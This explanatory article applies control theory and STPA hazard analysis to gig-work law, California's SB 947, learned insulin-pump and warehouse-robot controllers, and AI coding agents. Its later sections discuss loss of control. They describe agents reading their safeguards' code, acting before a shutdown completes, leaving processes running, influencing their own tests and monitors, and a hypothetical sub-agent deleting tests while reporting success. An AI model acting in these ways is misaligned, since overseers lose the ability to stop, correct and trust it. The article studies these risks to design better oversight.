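The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, uses a similar idea of control to decide who is an employee. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law presumes employment where the facts indicate "direction and control". Those facts include automated monitoring and decisions, and they outweigh the wording of the contract. A platform that disagrees must prove that the worker is not an employee.

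The directive also changes the control loop. According to Human Rights Watch, it bans firing by algorithm and limits feedback by forbidding platforms to track workers off duty or monitor their private conversations. Platforms must explain how their systems evaluate people and consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes, which should help workers keep their model of the software up to date. Workers can also ask for human review of significant decisions and contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports.

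Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU will have to wait. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), although Malta and Cyprus already had laws granting platform workers employee status.

### Does a human signature restore control?

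California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, covers a narrower set of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* gives its starting date as 1 July 2027. The act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use output that the person cannot corroborate.

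This does more than require a signature, because the output can't be used if the reviewer doesn't find support for it. The reviewer therefore has real authority on the first part of the test. The employer determines the consequences of disagreeing and the time available. A reviewer with a target of 100 cases a day has about five minutes for each, and she falls behind whenever she investigates one properly.

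The law is weakest on independent information. The reviewer may corroborate the output with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, but also with the information the system itself used. Rechecking that information can catch a miscount, but it can't reveal a fact missing from the data. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A reviewer opens the employee's file, finds that the person was on protected leave, and rejects the report. If she had checked only the timecards, she would have found every absence the AI counted and confirmed its mistake.

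California Legislature's *SB 947* summarises an earlier version of the bill, which would have required an "independent investigation" whenever an automated output assisted such a decision. The reviewer would have had to read the file, and employers would have paid more, particularly in routine cases where the system is right.

The word "primarily" leaves another gap. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that the similar bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 gave no clear guidance on when relying "primarily" on a system becomes relying "solely" on it. The boundary between relying "primarily" on a system and treating it as one factor among several seems just as important, because an employer that convinces itself the AI was only one factor may conclude that it doesn't have to corroborate the AI's output at all.

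Human review also comes late in the process. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, while the version Newsom vetoed would also have covered job assignments and evaluations. Suppose scheduling software keeps giving an employee the busiest shifts, so her customers wait longer and her ratings fall. Someone reviewing her dismissal may find that the poor ratings are genuine, but would have to compare shifts across employees, not just read her file, to see that the schedule caused them. Legislators also dropped the protections for gig workers, ITPro reports, so the law does not cover the couriers whom software directs most closely.

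Finally, the reviewer needs to learn when she was wrong. A physician who dismisses a sepsis alarm will usually find out within days whether the infant was ill, but a manager who approves a mistaken firing may never learn of the mistake. The fired worker is best placed to report it. California's law gives that worker a written notice, someone to contact and, on request, a description of the data used. These come after the decision, so they may correct the employer's later decisions without reversing the first.

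## What changes when an AI is the controller?

An AI can also act on a process directly, with no person between its output and the effect. Its control loop has the same parts as a thermostat's, but its process model and control algorithm come from training rather than from a person. An engineer can point to a thermostat's process model, which is the number it stores, and to its control algorithm, which is the rule that turns the heat on. In an AI controller, both are usually contained in one large set of numbers, and there is no specification to compare them with.

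Flaws in a learned controller are harder to find before an accident. Under the written requirements at the English chemical plant, the software had to freeze the controls after any fault, so a reviewer could have asked what would happen if catalyst had just been added. A learned controller has no such written rule to question, so its developers have to put it in many situations and watch what it does.

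Most of STPA still works, because analysts can list dangerous actions without knowing how the software produces them. The last step is harder, because analysts have to explain why the software would take one of those actions.

### An insulin pump that learns its doses

One of the three cases behind the PHASE guideline is an "artificial pancreas" for people with diabetes, in which software sets the doses for an insulin pump. Rismani and colleagues write that the software in existing devices does not use machine learning. Researchers in Canada are developing a version that does, to tailor doses to each person. Clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses and people from minorities, so the standard doses may not suit them as well.

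The new software is a reinforcement learning agent. During training, it tries doses in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for good results, and shifts towards doses that produce higher rewards.

```
        Reinforcement learning agent
 dose size,  |                 ^  glucose
 dose time   v                 |  readings
       Insulin pump      Glucose monitor
 insulin     |                 ^  glucose
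             v                 |
                 Patient
```

The patient receives insulin and supplies readings through the monitor but sends nothing directly to the pump or the agent. Rismani and colleagues count the monitor as a controller too, but it is a sensor by the *STPA Handbook*'s definitions because it reports glucose without constraining anything.

The analysis has two hazards, a dose larger than the patient needs and a dose smaller than the patient needs. It found 17 unsafe control actions. All four kinds can occur in this loop:

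1. The action is missing. The pump fails to deliver insulin after a meal, and glucose climbs.
2. The action is wrong. The agent sets too large a dose, and glucose falls dangerously low.
3. The timing is wrong. The agent delays the dose, so glucose rises first and may drop too far later.
4. The duration is wrong. The pump goes on infusing after glucose has already fallen.

An insulin dose that is appropriate after dinner can be dangerous before a run. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) accounts for this by mathematically defining an action as unsafe if taking it in the patient's current state puts them on a path to a hazard.

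### Sensing, process model or choice of action

Suppose the pump delivers far too much insulin. The mistake could have started in any of these places:

- **Sensing.** The monitor reports high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal.
- **Process model.** The reading is correct, but the agent's estimate of the patient leaves out a dose from an hour ago that is still working.
- **Choice of action.** The estimate is correct too, but training rewarded fast drops in glucose, so the agent picks a dose that is too strong.

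The device logs the same large dose in all of these cases, but each needs a different fix. Developers can check the monitor against a blood test. If the software predicts glucose before it picks a dose, they can compare the predictions with later readings. They can also run the agent in a simulator, where they know the patient's true state, and examine which doses it chooses.

These checks are less conclusive when a single network turns readings straight into doses, because it has no separate estimate to inspect. If the developers gave it the same glucose reading with and without a recent dose and its output didn't change, they would know that the recent dose has no effect on its choice, but not whether the network lacks any trace of that dose or contains one that never affects the output.

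Rismani and colleagues describe the agent's map of its surroundings as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. But the reward is closer to a training target. It shapes the policy, the learned rule that turns readings into doses, and the device runs this policy. Someone can therefore learn from the reward function what training favoured without knowing what the policy will do for a particular patient.

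Their seven loss scenarios reflect this difficulty. Three concern the monitor, which may give faulty readings, break, or sample at the wrong rate. Two concern the pump, which may be physically damaged or respond badly to the agent's commands. The other two are an improperly designed or trained agent and an improper reward. "Improper training" could cover almost any mistake the agent makes, whereas an engineer can measure a sampling rate.

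### What people still control

The study's other two diagrams show the people around the device. None of them approves individual doses.

| Person | What the person controls | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reward, the training simulation, the agent's inputs, the tests | Before use and at updates |
| Physician | Whether to prescribe the device, and the treatment plan around it | When seeing the patient or reviewing data |
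| Caregiver | Help when the device fails or the patient is unwell | Within minutes, if the caregiver notices |
| Patient | Nothing in the study's diagrams | |

The developer has the most influence over the doses but cannot help if something goes wrong at night. The caregiver can help then, but may misread an alert or not notice that a sensor has come off.

Some of the developer's mistakes would also not show until the device was in use. The agent's reward might favour quick drops in glucose over long-term health. If the simulated patients all resemble the people who usually enter clinical trials, the agent may give the wrong doses to everyone else, the people personalised dosing was supposed to help.

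The patient's row probably lists too little. A real patient could eat something sweet or, presumably, disconnect the pump. The diagram also gives the patient no way to announce a meal, so the agent has to infer it from rising glucose. A button for announcing meals would give the agent feedback before the hazard occurs. Rismani and colleagues did not analyse how the device would operate in practice, because the technology is still at the research stage.

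### How much the AI may change

The insulin agent might keep the same policy after release, or it might go on adjusting to its wearer. In the second case, an analysis of the policy on the day of release soon goes out of date. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify AI controllers by what they have authority to change while they run. They name four decision variables:

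- **Controller parameters** are the numbers inside the control algorithm, such as how strongly it reacts to a high reading.
- **Choice of controller** is which of several control algorithms is active.
- **Workflow** is which components run and how they connect, for example whether a planning step comes before the control algorithm.
- **Goal** is what the controller tries to achieve, such as a target range for glucose.

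Their five levels of authority build on one another, so an AI at level 4 can also do everything at levels 2 and 3. Applied to an insulin pump, they might look like this:

| Level | What the AI may change while it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A trained network sets doses, and its weights stay the same |
| 2 | Controller parameters and its own memory | The software updates its estimate of how strongly this patient responds to insulin |
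| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool to use | It switches between a daytime and an exercise program |
| 4 | The workflow | It inserts a meal-prediction step before the dosing step |
| 5 | The goal and the design of the controller | It raises the target range after several lows and generates a new dosing program to suit |

Eslami and Yu call this authority "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy. A system is autonomous if it produces control actions without outside intervention, and it has agency if it can change how it produces them. The pump at level 1 is fully autonomous because it may run for months without anyone touching it, but it has no authority over its own design.

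A car can also have the opposite combination, working with goals but controlling little of the motion. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles that interpret a request such as "take me to a quiet place" and give guidance while a person drives. The paper puts automated emergency braking at the bottom of its scale, although it needs no driver.

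That scale runs from 0 to 4 and also counts conversation, social skill and ethical reasoning, so "level 3" means different things on the two scales. For hazard analysis, the variables in Eslami and Yu's version are more useful because each identifies something that might later change. The level alone is a poor indicator of danger, since a level 1 pump with a bad policy can kill someone, while a level 5 system that only recommends music probably can't.

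Eslami and Yu count only changes the AI makes during operation. If a manufacturer retrains the pump's network every month and tests it before release, the pump stays at level 1 and the manufacturer is the controller above it. Software that retrained the network every night and installed the result without anyone's approval would fit level 2 better, even if its designers called it maintenance.

### Why two safe changes can be unsafe together

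Eslami and Yu also ask when such a system is stable, meaning it returns to its target after a disturbance. Engineers already have stability conditions for a controller that adapts slowly, and others for a system that switches between controllers, but an AI at level 3 may do both at once.

Suppose one number measures how far the system is from its target. While one controller runs with constant parameters, this distance shrinks at a rate of at least γ. Adaptation interferes, because the parameters move while the controller is still settling the system. It can use up as much as Lρ of the shrinking rate, where ρ is the speed of adaptation and L is the system's sensitivity to it. Switching adds sudden jumps. A state that is almost settled for one controller may be well off balance for the next, so each switch can multiply the distance by up to ν. The system settles if it has enough time between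 switches to undo the jump:

```
average time between switches  >  ln ν / (γ − Lρ)
```

Faster adaptation shrinks the denominator, so the controller has to wait longer between switches. If Lρ reaches γ, no waiting time satisfies the condition.

With the constants from Eslami and Yu's simulation (γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8), a controller that does not adapt has to average more than 1.30 seconds between switches. Switching every 1.5 seconds meets this requirement. In the worst case, each switch multiplies the distance by 2.2, but the distance then shrinks to 40% of that before the next switch, a net fall of 12% per cycle. Adaptation at a speed of 0.15 is also acceptable if the AI never switches. When the AI does both, the distance shrinks only to 48% between switches, so in the worst case it grows by about 6% per cycle. Adaptation has raised the minimum average time between switches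 to 1.61 seconds.

An AI that always chooses the controller that looks best at the moment could switch too often, even if each switch is reasonable given the information available. A simple remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the condition for switching one way and the condition for switching back. For example, a thermostat that turns on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has a gap of two degrees. If the room never warms or cools faster than a tenth of a degree per minute, switches will be at least 20 minutes apart.

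Delay uses up the same margin, and so do changes to the workflow and the goal. Eslami and Yu therefore speak of a stability budget that all these activities share. Two of their simulated runs divide it as follows:

| | Run that settles | Run that diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rate available | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
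| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The diverging run is weak evidence for the combined effect, because adaptation and switching each exceed the whole budget on their own. A better test would use settings that are each safe alone but fail together. The equation printed for the simulated system also does not contain the adapting parameter, so as written, adaptation could not have affected the result.

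The evidence on switching is stronger. In another simulation, two versions of a controller each kept the system stable, but frequent switching between them destabilised it, while infrequent switching did not. With no delay, Eslami and Yu found the stability boundary at a switching time of about 1.2 or 1.35 seconds (they give both figures), close to the predicted 1.30. This match may be partly luck, because they took γ from the two controllers alone, while the simulated equation has a further term that remains even when the delay is zero. Adding that term lowers the slower controller's shrinking rate from 0.61 to about 0.10.

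The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable. The example with switches every 1.5 seconds loses its guarantee but might still settle. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish when a large language model makes the decisions. Without the constants, designers can still slow the adaptation, space out the switches and shorten the delays, but they cannot calculate how much is enough.

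### A supervisor that can overrule the AI

A common safeguard is to put a simpler controller above the learned one, with authority to veto its actions or substitute others. This supervisor only has to recognise dangerous actions, not find the best one, so engineers can often write its rules by hand and check them.

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presented such a design for Amazon Robotics at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The robots carry stock through warehouses at up to two metres per second, among people. A neural network combines data from a laser scanner and a depth camera to work out what is nearby, and separate software then chooses the route and speed. Because these parts are separate, it is easier to see where an error began than in a network that goes straight from readings to doses:

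- A passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the blind spot. This is a sensing error.
- Workers wear yellow vests, which do not match the network's training data, so its picture of the surroundings is wrong although no part has failed. This is an error in the process model.
- The robot slows down for a person within two metres, but to 1.5 metres per second when the limit is 1.0. This is an error in the choice of action.

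In the baseline design, which Negri analysed with STPA, the safety logic can either let the robot run or stop it, and the human operator receives only periodic logs. In one scenario, a change in the lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm.

The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor sits between the operator and the robot's navigation software. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors, and a predictor estimates what will happen next. A decision engine can then change the robot's mode, limit its speed or order an emergency stop. If the monitor detects a problem with the inputs or sensors, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. The robot must also acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, or the supervisor sends it again. In the baseline, radio interference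 could block an emergency stop command without the robot detecting that it had missed one.

A robot at full speed can travel a few metres in two seconds, so this response cannot protect someone who steps out in front of the robot. The supervisor makes the robot more cautious when its perception becomes doubtful, but does not improve that perception. Protecting the person still depends on the network to detect them and on the original controller, which must order a stop within 100 milliseconds of detection. Negri's target for the network is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which could leave as many as 1,000 undetected.

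The slides report that the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements. At the time of the talk, though, Amazon was still working on the analysis, architecture and simulation, and had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. The figures are therefore targets, and the claim means only that each requirement has a component assigned to it.

A supervisor can also make things worse. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of supervisor, called shields, on learned controllers for diabetes. A shield with rigid rules often gave worse results than no shield. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they made glucose swing back and forth. The shield responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, so it then recommended a meal, which pushed glucose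 up again.

A shield that predicted the effects of the controller's proposed actions and adjusted its choices did better than the rigid rules in most settings. But because it depended on those proposals, the rules sometimes did better when the controller was poor. This is awkward for designers, who most need a supervisor in that case.

A supervisor switches between controllers whenever it takes over or hands control back, so Eslami and Yu's warning about frequent switching applies to it too. In one of Negri's nine unsafe control actions, a robot starts moving again because its network's confidence has recovered, while a person is still 0.8 metres away. Requiring more clearance to restart than to stop would help prevent this.

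A supervisor also needs something safe to do after it vetoes an action. A warehouse robot can usually stop, although a robot stuck in the wrong place is one of Negri's hazards. An insulin pump has no equivalent safe action, because withholding insulin also harms the patient. Its supervisor has to choose a dose, which requires its own process model. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors* proposes that engineers and clinicians write the safety rules and software then refine them using simulation data. The rules stay readable and fit the patient better, but any errors in the simulation carry over into them.

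### What the supervisor must be able to sense

A supervisor can enforce a limit only if it can tell when the system is approaching it. The robot and the pump have similar needs:

| What the supervisor must sense | Warehouse robot | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| How near the hazard is | Distance to the nearest person, and speed | Glucose level, and how fast it is changing |
| Effects still to come | Braking distance | Insulin from earlier doses that is still working |
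| The condition of the sensors | A weakening signal from the laser scanner | A reading that disagrees with a blood test |
| Whether conditions are unfamiliar to the AI | New lighting or clothing | An illness or a pattern of meals absent from training |
| Whether a command took effect | An acknowledgement, then a drop in speed | Flow from the pump, then a change in glucose |

The last row requires feedback on the robot's speed, because an acknowledgement shows only that the command arrived, not that the robot slowed down. The signal at Three Mile Island had the same weakness as an acknowledgement, because it reflected the command to the valve and not the valve's position.

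The supervisor also can't rely on the AI's confidence. In another of Negri's unsafe control actions, the network receives unfamiliar input and returns a wrong answer with high confidence, so a supervisor that stepped in only at low confidence wouldn't intervene.

Negri wants the operator to see several measures in real time, including the share of hazards the robot detects. Engineers can calculate this share in a simulation because they know how many people are present. In a warehouse, the robot has no record of the people it misses, so the measure could stay high while detection got worse. The supervisor would need a separate way to find people, such as radio tags on their clothing, that did not fail whenever the laser scanner did.

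## How do you model an AI agent that is controlled and also controls?

An insulin pump's software can only order doses, but a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, can rewrite a program, delete a database or start other agents. It also takes instructions from an engineer, so, like the bakery crew, it is a controlled process in one loop and a controller in another.

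Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, model a coding agent that works inside the AI company that made it. They say people have lost control when they can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm, which can happen even if a stop order works but arrives late.

The company is a generic one that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, many by Anthropic and OpenAI, without data on daily operations. They assume it already has reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for the agent. Their results show how such a design could fail, and a real company would have to check each result against its own controls.

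### Set the boundary and the losses

Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around the company and list six losses from its point of view: intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They concentrate on intellectual property and human control. They count theft of the model as a loss but exclude any harm the thieves then do to the public.

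They identify eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output enters the codebase without effective independent checks.
- Only automated filters decide which monitoring data reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match what the model can do.
- The agent works on a problem beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The agent acts faster than the people overseeing it can detect a problem and step in.
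- The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- Other systems depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely shut it down or undo its work.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and to describe states of the whole system, not causes. Eight hazards is within that range, but the filtering of monitoring data looks more like a cause, because it does no damage itself but may explain why a person steps in too late. Another analyst might have left it for the last step. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different structures and find different hazards. They think the method lets others inspect these judgments but does not remove them.

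Each hazard then leads to constraints at three levels. For example, the agent must have only the permissions it needs. If it has too many, the system must detect and revoke the excess before the agent uses it. If the agent has already used the excess permissions and caused a loss, the company must undo the changes and remove any accounts the agent created.

### Assign the jobs and draw the loops

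The next step is to divide each constraint into responsibilities. For example, one constraint might be that the agent's code must pass an independent check before it joins the shared codebase. The agent must then submit every change for review, the engineer must read the change before endorsing it, a second person must approve or reject it, and someone must set the review rules and make sure reviewers have enough time. Leveson and Thomas name the controllers before they assign responsibilities, but listing the responsibilities first makes it easier to notice one that nobody holds.

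Carlucci and colleagues have three controllers: safety and security oversight, the software engineer and the agent. The codebase is at the bottom.

```
               [        Safety and security oversight        ]
 rules,         |   ^ incident        stop,     |   ^ session logs,
 training       v   | reports         replace   |   | alerts
               [  Engineer  ]         output    |   |
 instructions,  |   ^ replies,                  |   |
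 permissions,   |   | code changes              |   |
 stop           v   |                           v   |
               [               AI coding agent               ]
 write code,    |   ^ file contents,
 run commands   v   | test results
               [  Codebase  ]
```

The engineer and the agent each have a controller above them and a process below. Oversight can also bypass the engineer and act on the agent directly, by stopping it or replacing its output with a more trusted model's.

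An agent sometimes asks for permission to run a command outside its approved list. The request is feedback, not an order, like a pilot's declaration of an emergency. In practice, this distinction may weaken, because an engineer who approves every request without reading it leaves the decision to the agent. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically.

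They do not write out the controllers' process models, which an analyst needs in order to trace causes. The control actions suggest what each model should contain:

| Controller | What its process model should cover | How the model could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Which agents are running, what they can do and how much of their activity the monitors see | The company has upgraded the agent, but oversight still expects the old one's abilities |
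| Engineer | What the agent has changed, what remains to be done and which permissions it has | The agent's summary mentions tests that it never ran |
| Agent | What the engineer wants, what it may touch and what the files now contain | The engineer has cancelled the task, but the agent has not received the message |

Unlike a valve or an oven, the agent may also have information about its controllers. OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues' list of causes includes an agent that detects an incoming stop order and acts before the shutdown completes.

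### Test each action

The analyst now asks how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways. The same questions apply to an order that the agent receives and to one that it gives:

| Form | Oversight stops the agent | The agent writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent is producing harmful output and oversight does not stop it | The agent does not write the code for a valid task |
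| Wrong | Oversight stops an agent that is working normally | The code contains a vulnerability or a backdoor |
| Mistimed | The order comes after the agent has produced harmful output | The agent starts before it has the full instructions, or continues after the engineer cancels the task |
| Wrong duration | No entry | No entry |

A needless stop can do damage if it interrupts the agent halfway through an operation, such as after it has deleted an old database table but before it has written the new one. A false alarm can also make people slower to issue or follow the next order to stop.

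Carlucci and colleagues test seven control actions and leave the duration column empty for all of them. The column could apply to permissions, since an engineer might grant extra access for one task and leave it in place for months. They still catch this problem, but record it as a failure to change permissions that exceed the task.

Two omissions matter more. None of the seven actions applies to the engineer, although Carlucci and colleagues count the engineer as a controlled process. The "rules, training" arrow in the drawing comes from a different part of their study. The seven actions also leave out the decision to approve a change for the shared codebase, even though one of the study's hazards is code entering it without an independent check. Asking the four questions about that decision also gives useful answers. A reviewer may approve a faulty change, reject an urgent security fix,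 or approve a change before the test results arrive.

### Why the stop order comes too late

John Thomas's formal procedure sorts causes by where the trouble begins. The controller may decide badly despite correct feedback, or receive feedback that is wrong or late. The order may fail to get through, or the process may receive it and not respond as expected. Carlucci and colleagues link four causes to a late stop order from oversight:

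| Cause | Where the trouble begins | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The decision procedure is slow | Decision | Let the reviewer on duty stop an agent without further approval |
| The warning waits in a queue or gets lost | Feedback | Check actions while the agent is working |
| Routine alerts bury the warning | Feedback | Rank alerts by possible harm and add reviewers when volume rises |
| Automated systems have already used the harmful output | Controlled process | Hold changes back until the monitor has checked them |

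Suppose an agent starts a task at 9:00 and at 9:20 weakens an access check in the company's software. A hurried colleague approves the change, which goes live at 9:40. The session ends at 13:00, a monitor flags it, and a reviewer opens the alert at 13:30. The reviewer needs a manager's approval to stop the agent, which takes another 20 minutes. The stop order reaches the agent at 13:50, 50 minutes after it finished the task. By then, the weakened check has been live for over four hours.

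The delays in this example are plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their agents after a session, and OpenAI has reported a review delay of about 30 minutes. When the agent in the study works with high autonomy, separate classifiers can block some risky actions immediately, but a classifier would have to recognise the weakened check as risky.

If the monitor read each action as it happened, with the same delays for review and approval, the order would arrive only 20 minutes sooner, at 10:10, still half an hour after the change went live. Holding every approved change for an hour would keep this one out until 10:40, which would give oversight enough time. Oversight would also have to cancel the waiting change, since stopping an agent does not withdraw the work it has submitted. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint that the company must slow the agent or hold back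 its output if the agent outpaces oversight.

They do not link the late order to their hazard about speed, though it seems the closest match. Their table also does not list slow transmission of the order as a cause, although elsewhere it includes an order that another controller has to relay.

The way they produced the list may explain such gaps. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general causes. The researchers warn that this method can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tool that assists with a hazard analysis. Its hazards include a model call that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the results.

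### Control actions with no named controller

STPA starts from a control structure that the analysts assume. To see how much of that structure companies have described, Carlucci and colleagues also used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed in 2015 for systems that exist only as a written concept. AI companies do not publish such a concept, so the researchers compiled one from company safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and laws that require some of these disclosures.

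The resulting model has 15 controllers, of which five are AI systems, four are pieces of infrastructure and six are human roles. It has 21 control relationships and produced about 50 items concerning completeness or consistency. The public documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail but give less information about who governs them. Four control actions have no named controller:

- Maintain the policy on what the model may access.
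- Assess catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model and write regular summaries.
- Pause or restrict the model, or send its work elsewhere, if confidence in it drops.
- Report safety incidents to the regulator.

Someone inside a company may well do each of these jobs, but an outsider can't tell who does or what information that person receives. Five of the 21 relationships also have no feedback channel in the public documents, including both in which a senior safety officer decides on deployment.

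Access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes (restricted environments where the agent runs) all enforce a policy, but the documents don't identify who writes it. If engineers add one reasonable exception a week and code reviewers examine each change separately, after a year the agent may have 52 exceptions that nobody has considered together.

Carlucci and colleagues also find that the safety officer can widen deployment by authorising temporary use before a full audit, while no named controller has matching authority to narrow it. The gap may be narrower than they claim, because their own table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. Still, nobody has named authority to pull back a model already in use when something goes wrong, which is when that authority would matter most.

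### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

A company could fill all these gaps and still lose control gradually. To examine this possibility, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel designed to study how normal variation in everyday work can combine into an accident. They divide the work into six functions. In the four active functions, an engineer develops software with the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks integrate it, and monitors watch the agent. The two background functions supply computing infrastructure and set policies.

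The analysis produced four patterns. In the first, called correlated control drift, the same pressures loosen several safeguards at once. People remove alert rules that never catch anything, permission exceptions accumulate, and reviewers face more changes in the same working day. If the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10% of faults, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If each miss rate doubles to 20%, eight in 1,000 do.

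A model upgrade can suddenly create a similar gap. The new model may work differently and do more, while the monitors still use the thresholds that suited the old one.

Codebase saturation takes months. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and over time it has written much of what it reads, including tests and documentation. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests may come to share it and pass code they should reject.

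The last pattern can occur in a single review. The agent submits code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads first. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation but not whether it is safe. A company could measure this effect by planting known faults and hiding the explanation from half the reviewers.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. FRAM depends on observing how people work, and they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, which they had to set aside for the agent. It assumes too that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade the monitors. They dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary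 software quality management, which makes the remaining four somewhat more credible.

### When an agent directs other agents

The diagram so far has one agent, but coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let an agent start others. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a main agent divides a task among sub-agents that can work in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, its own working context and a short list of tools, and it returns its results to the main agent. In a control structure, the sub-agents go between the main agent and the codebase.

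Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a slow set of software tests run in under five minutes without losing any coverage. The agent tells a sub-agent to get the tests under five minutes but doesn't mention coverage. The sub-agent deletes the slowest tests and truthfully reports that the tests now take four minutes, but doesn't mention the deletion. The agent passes this report on to the engineer.

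Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that a delegated task should specify roles, resource limits and how often to report progress. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has similar advice for individual prompts and adds that the sub-agent should know when to stop and report uncertainty. Applied to the tests, a good handover might look like this:

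| Direction | What to pass on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Goal | The tests run in under five minutes |
| Down | Limits | Do not delete, skip or weaken a test |
| Down | Resources | Edit test files only, and stop after an hour |
| Down | Proof of success | The tests still catch 20 bugs planted in advance |
| Up | Result | Running time before and after |
| Up | Changes | Every file edited and every test affected |
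| Up | Exceptions | Three tests cannot run faster without losing coverage |

The main agent often receives much less than this. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, it gets only the sub-agent's result, not its reasoning. This keeps the main agent's context small on a large task, but leaves it little evidence for detecting a misleading result. A list of changes and exceptions would take up far less space than the full reasoning and would have exposed the deleted tests.

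Longer chains make both problems worse. If each handover preserves a limit 95% of the time, the limit survives three handovers only about 86% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents may carry out any instruction that does not break an obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or refer it to a person.

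A more dependable approach is to enforce important limits outside the conversation. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), infrastructure calculates each agent's permissions, which the agent can't negotiate. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that its role allows and that the agent above it also has. If the main agent can't access customer records, no sub-agent can either, whatever its role allows.

The same design sets six ceilings for the whole chain: how many levels of delegation it may have, how much it may affect in total, how many irreversible actions it may take, how sensitive its data may be, how far it may combine domains, and how much computing it may use. These ceilings can fall along the chain but never rise. The totals have to cover the whole session, because ten sub-agents with a limit of five deletions each could delete 50 files. Combinations of actions also need limits, because one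 sub-agent might copy customer records into a shared file and another might publish the file, each within its own permissions. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes the general point that assurance for a single agent does not extend to a group.

Permissions can also expire. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes unconditional delegation from delegation that holds only under stated conditions or until a set time. A sub-agent could have write access for an hour, or only while a particular task is open.

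Existing tools do not always narrow permissions in this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, some of the main agent's permission modes override the mode set for a sub-agent. Someone who wants a sub-agent to review code without changing it should therefore remove the editing tools from its tool list. A diagram based only on the sub-agent's mode setting could show a constraint that the main agent's mode has overridden.

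Feedback has a similar weakness when agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A may be unable to observe C, because B might use a different monitoring system or want to keep its supplier private. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a cryptographically signed report. A would then rely on B's ability to monitor, which a third party would ideally certify. The signature would show that B wrote the report and that nobody altered it, but not that B had checked the right thing, so B could still sign a report that describes the faster tests as a success.

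A stop order also has to reach every agent in the chain. Carlucci and colleagues include among their causes an agent that leaves other processes running after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling credentials along the entire chain when one agent behaves suspiciously. That would cut off a sub-agent even if it never received the stop order.

### From constraints to rules that software enforces

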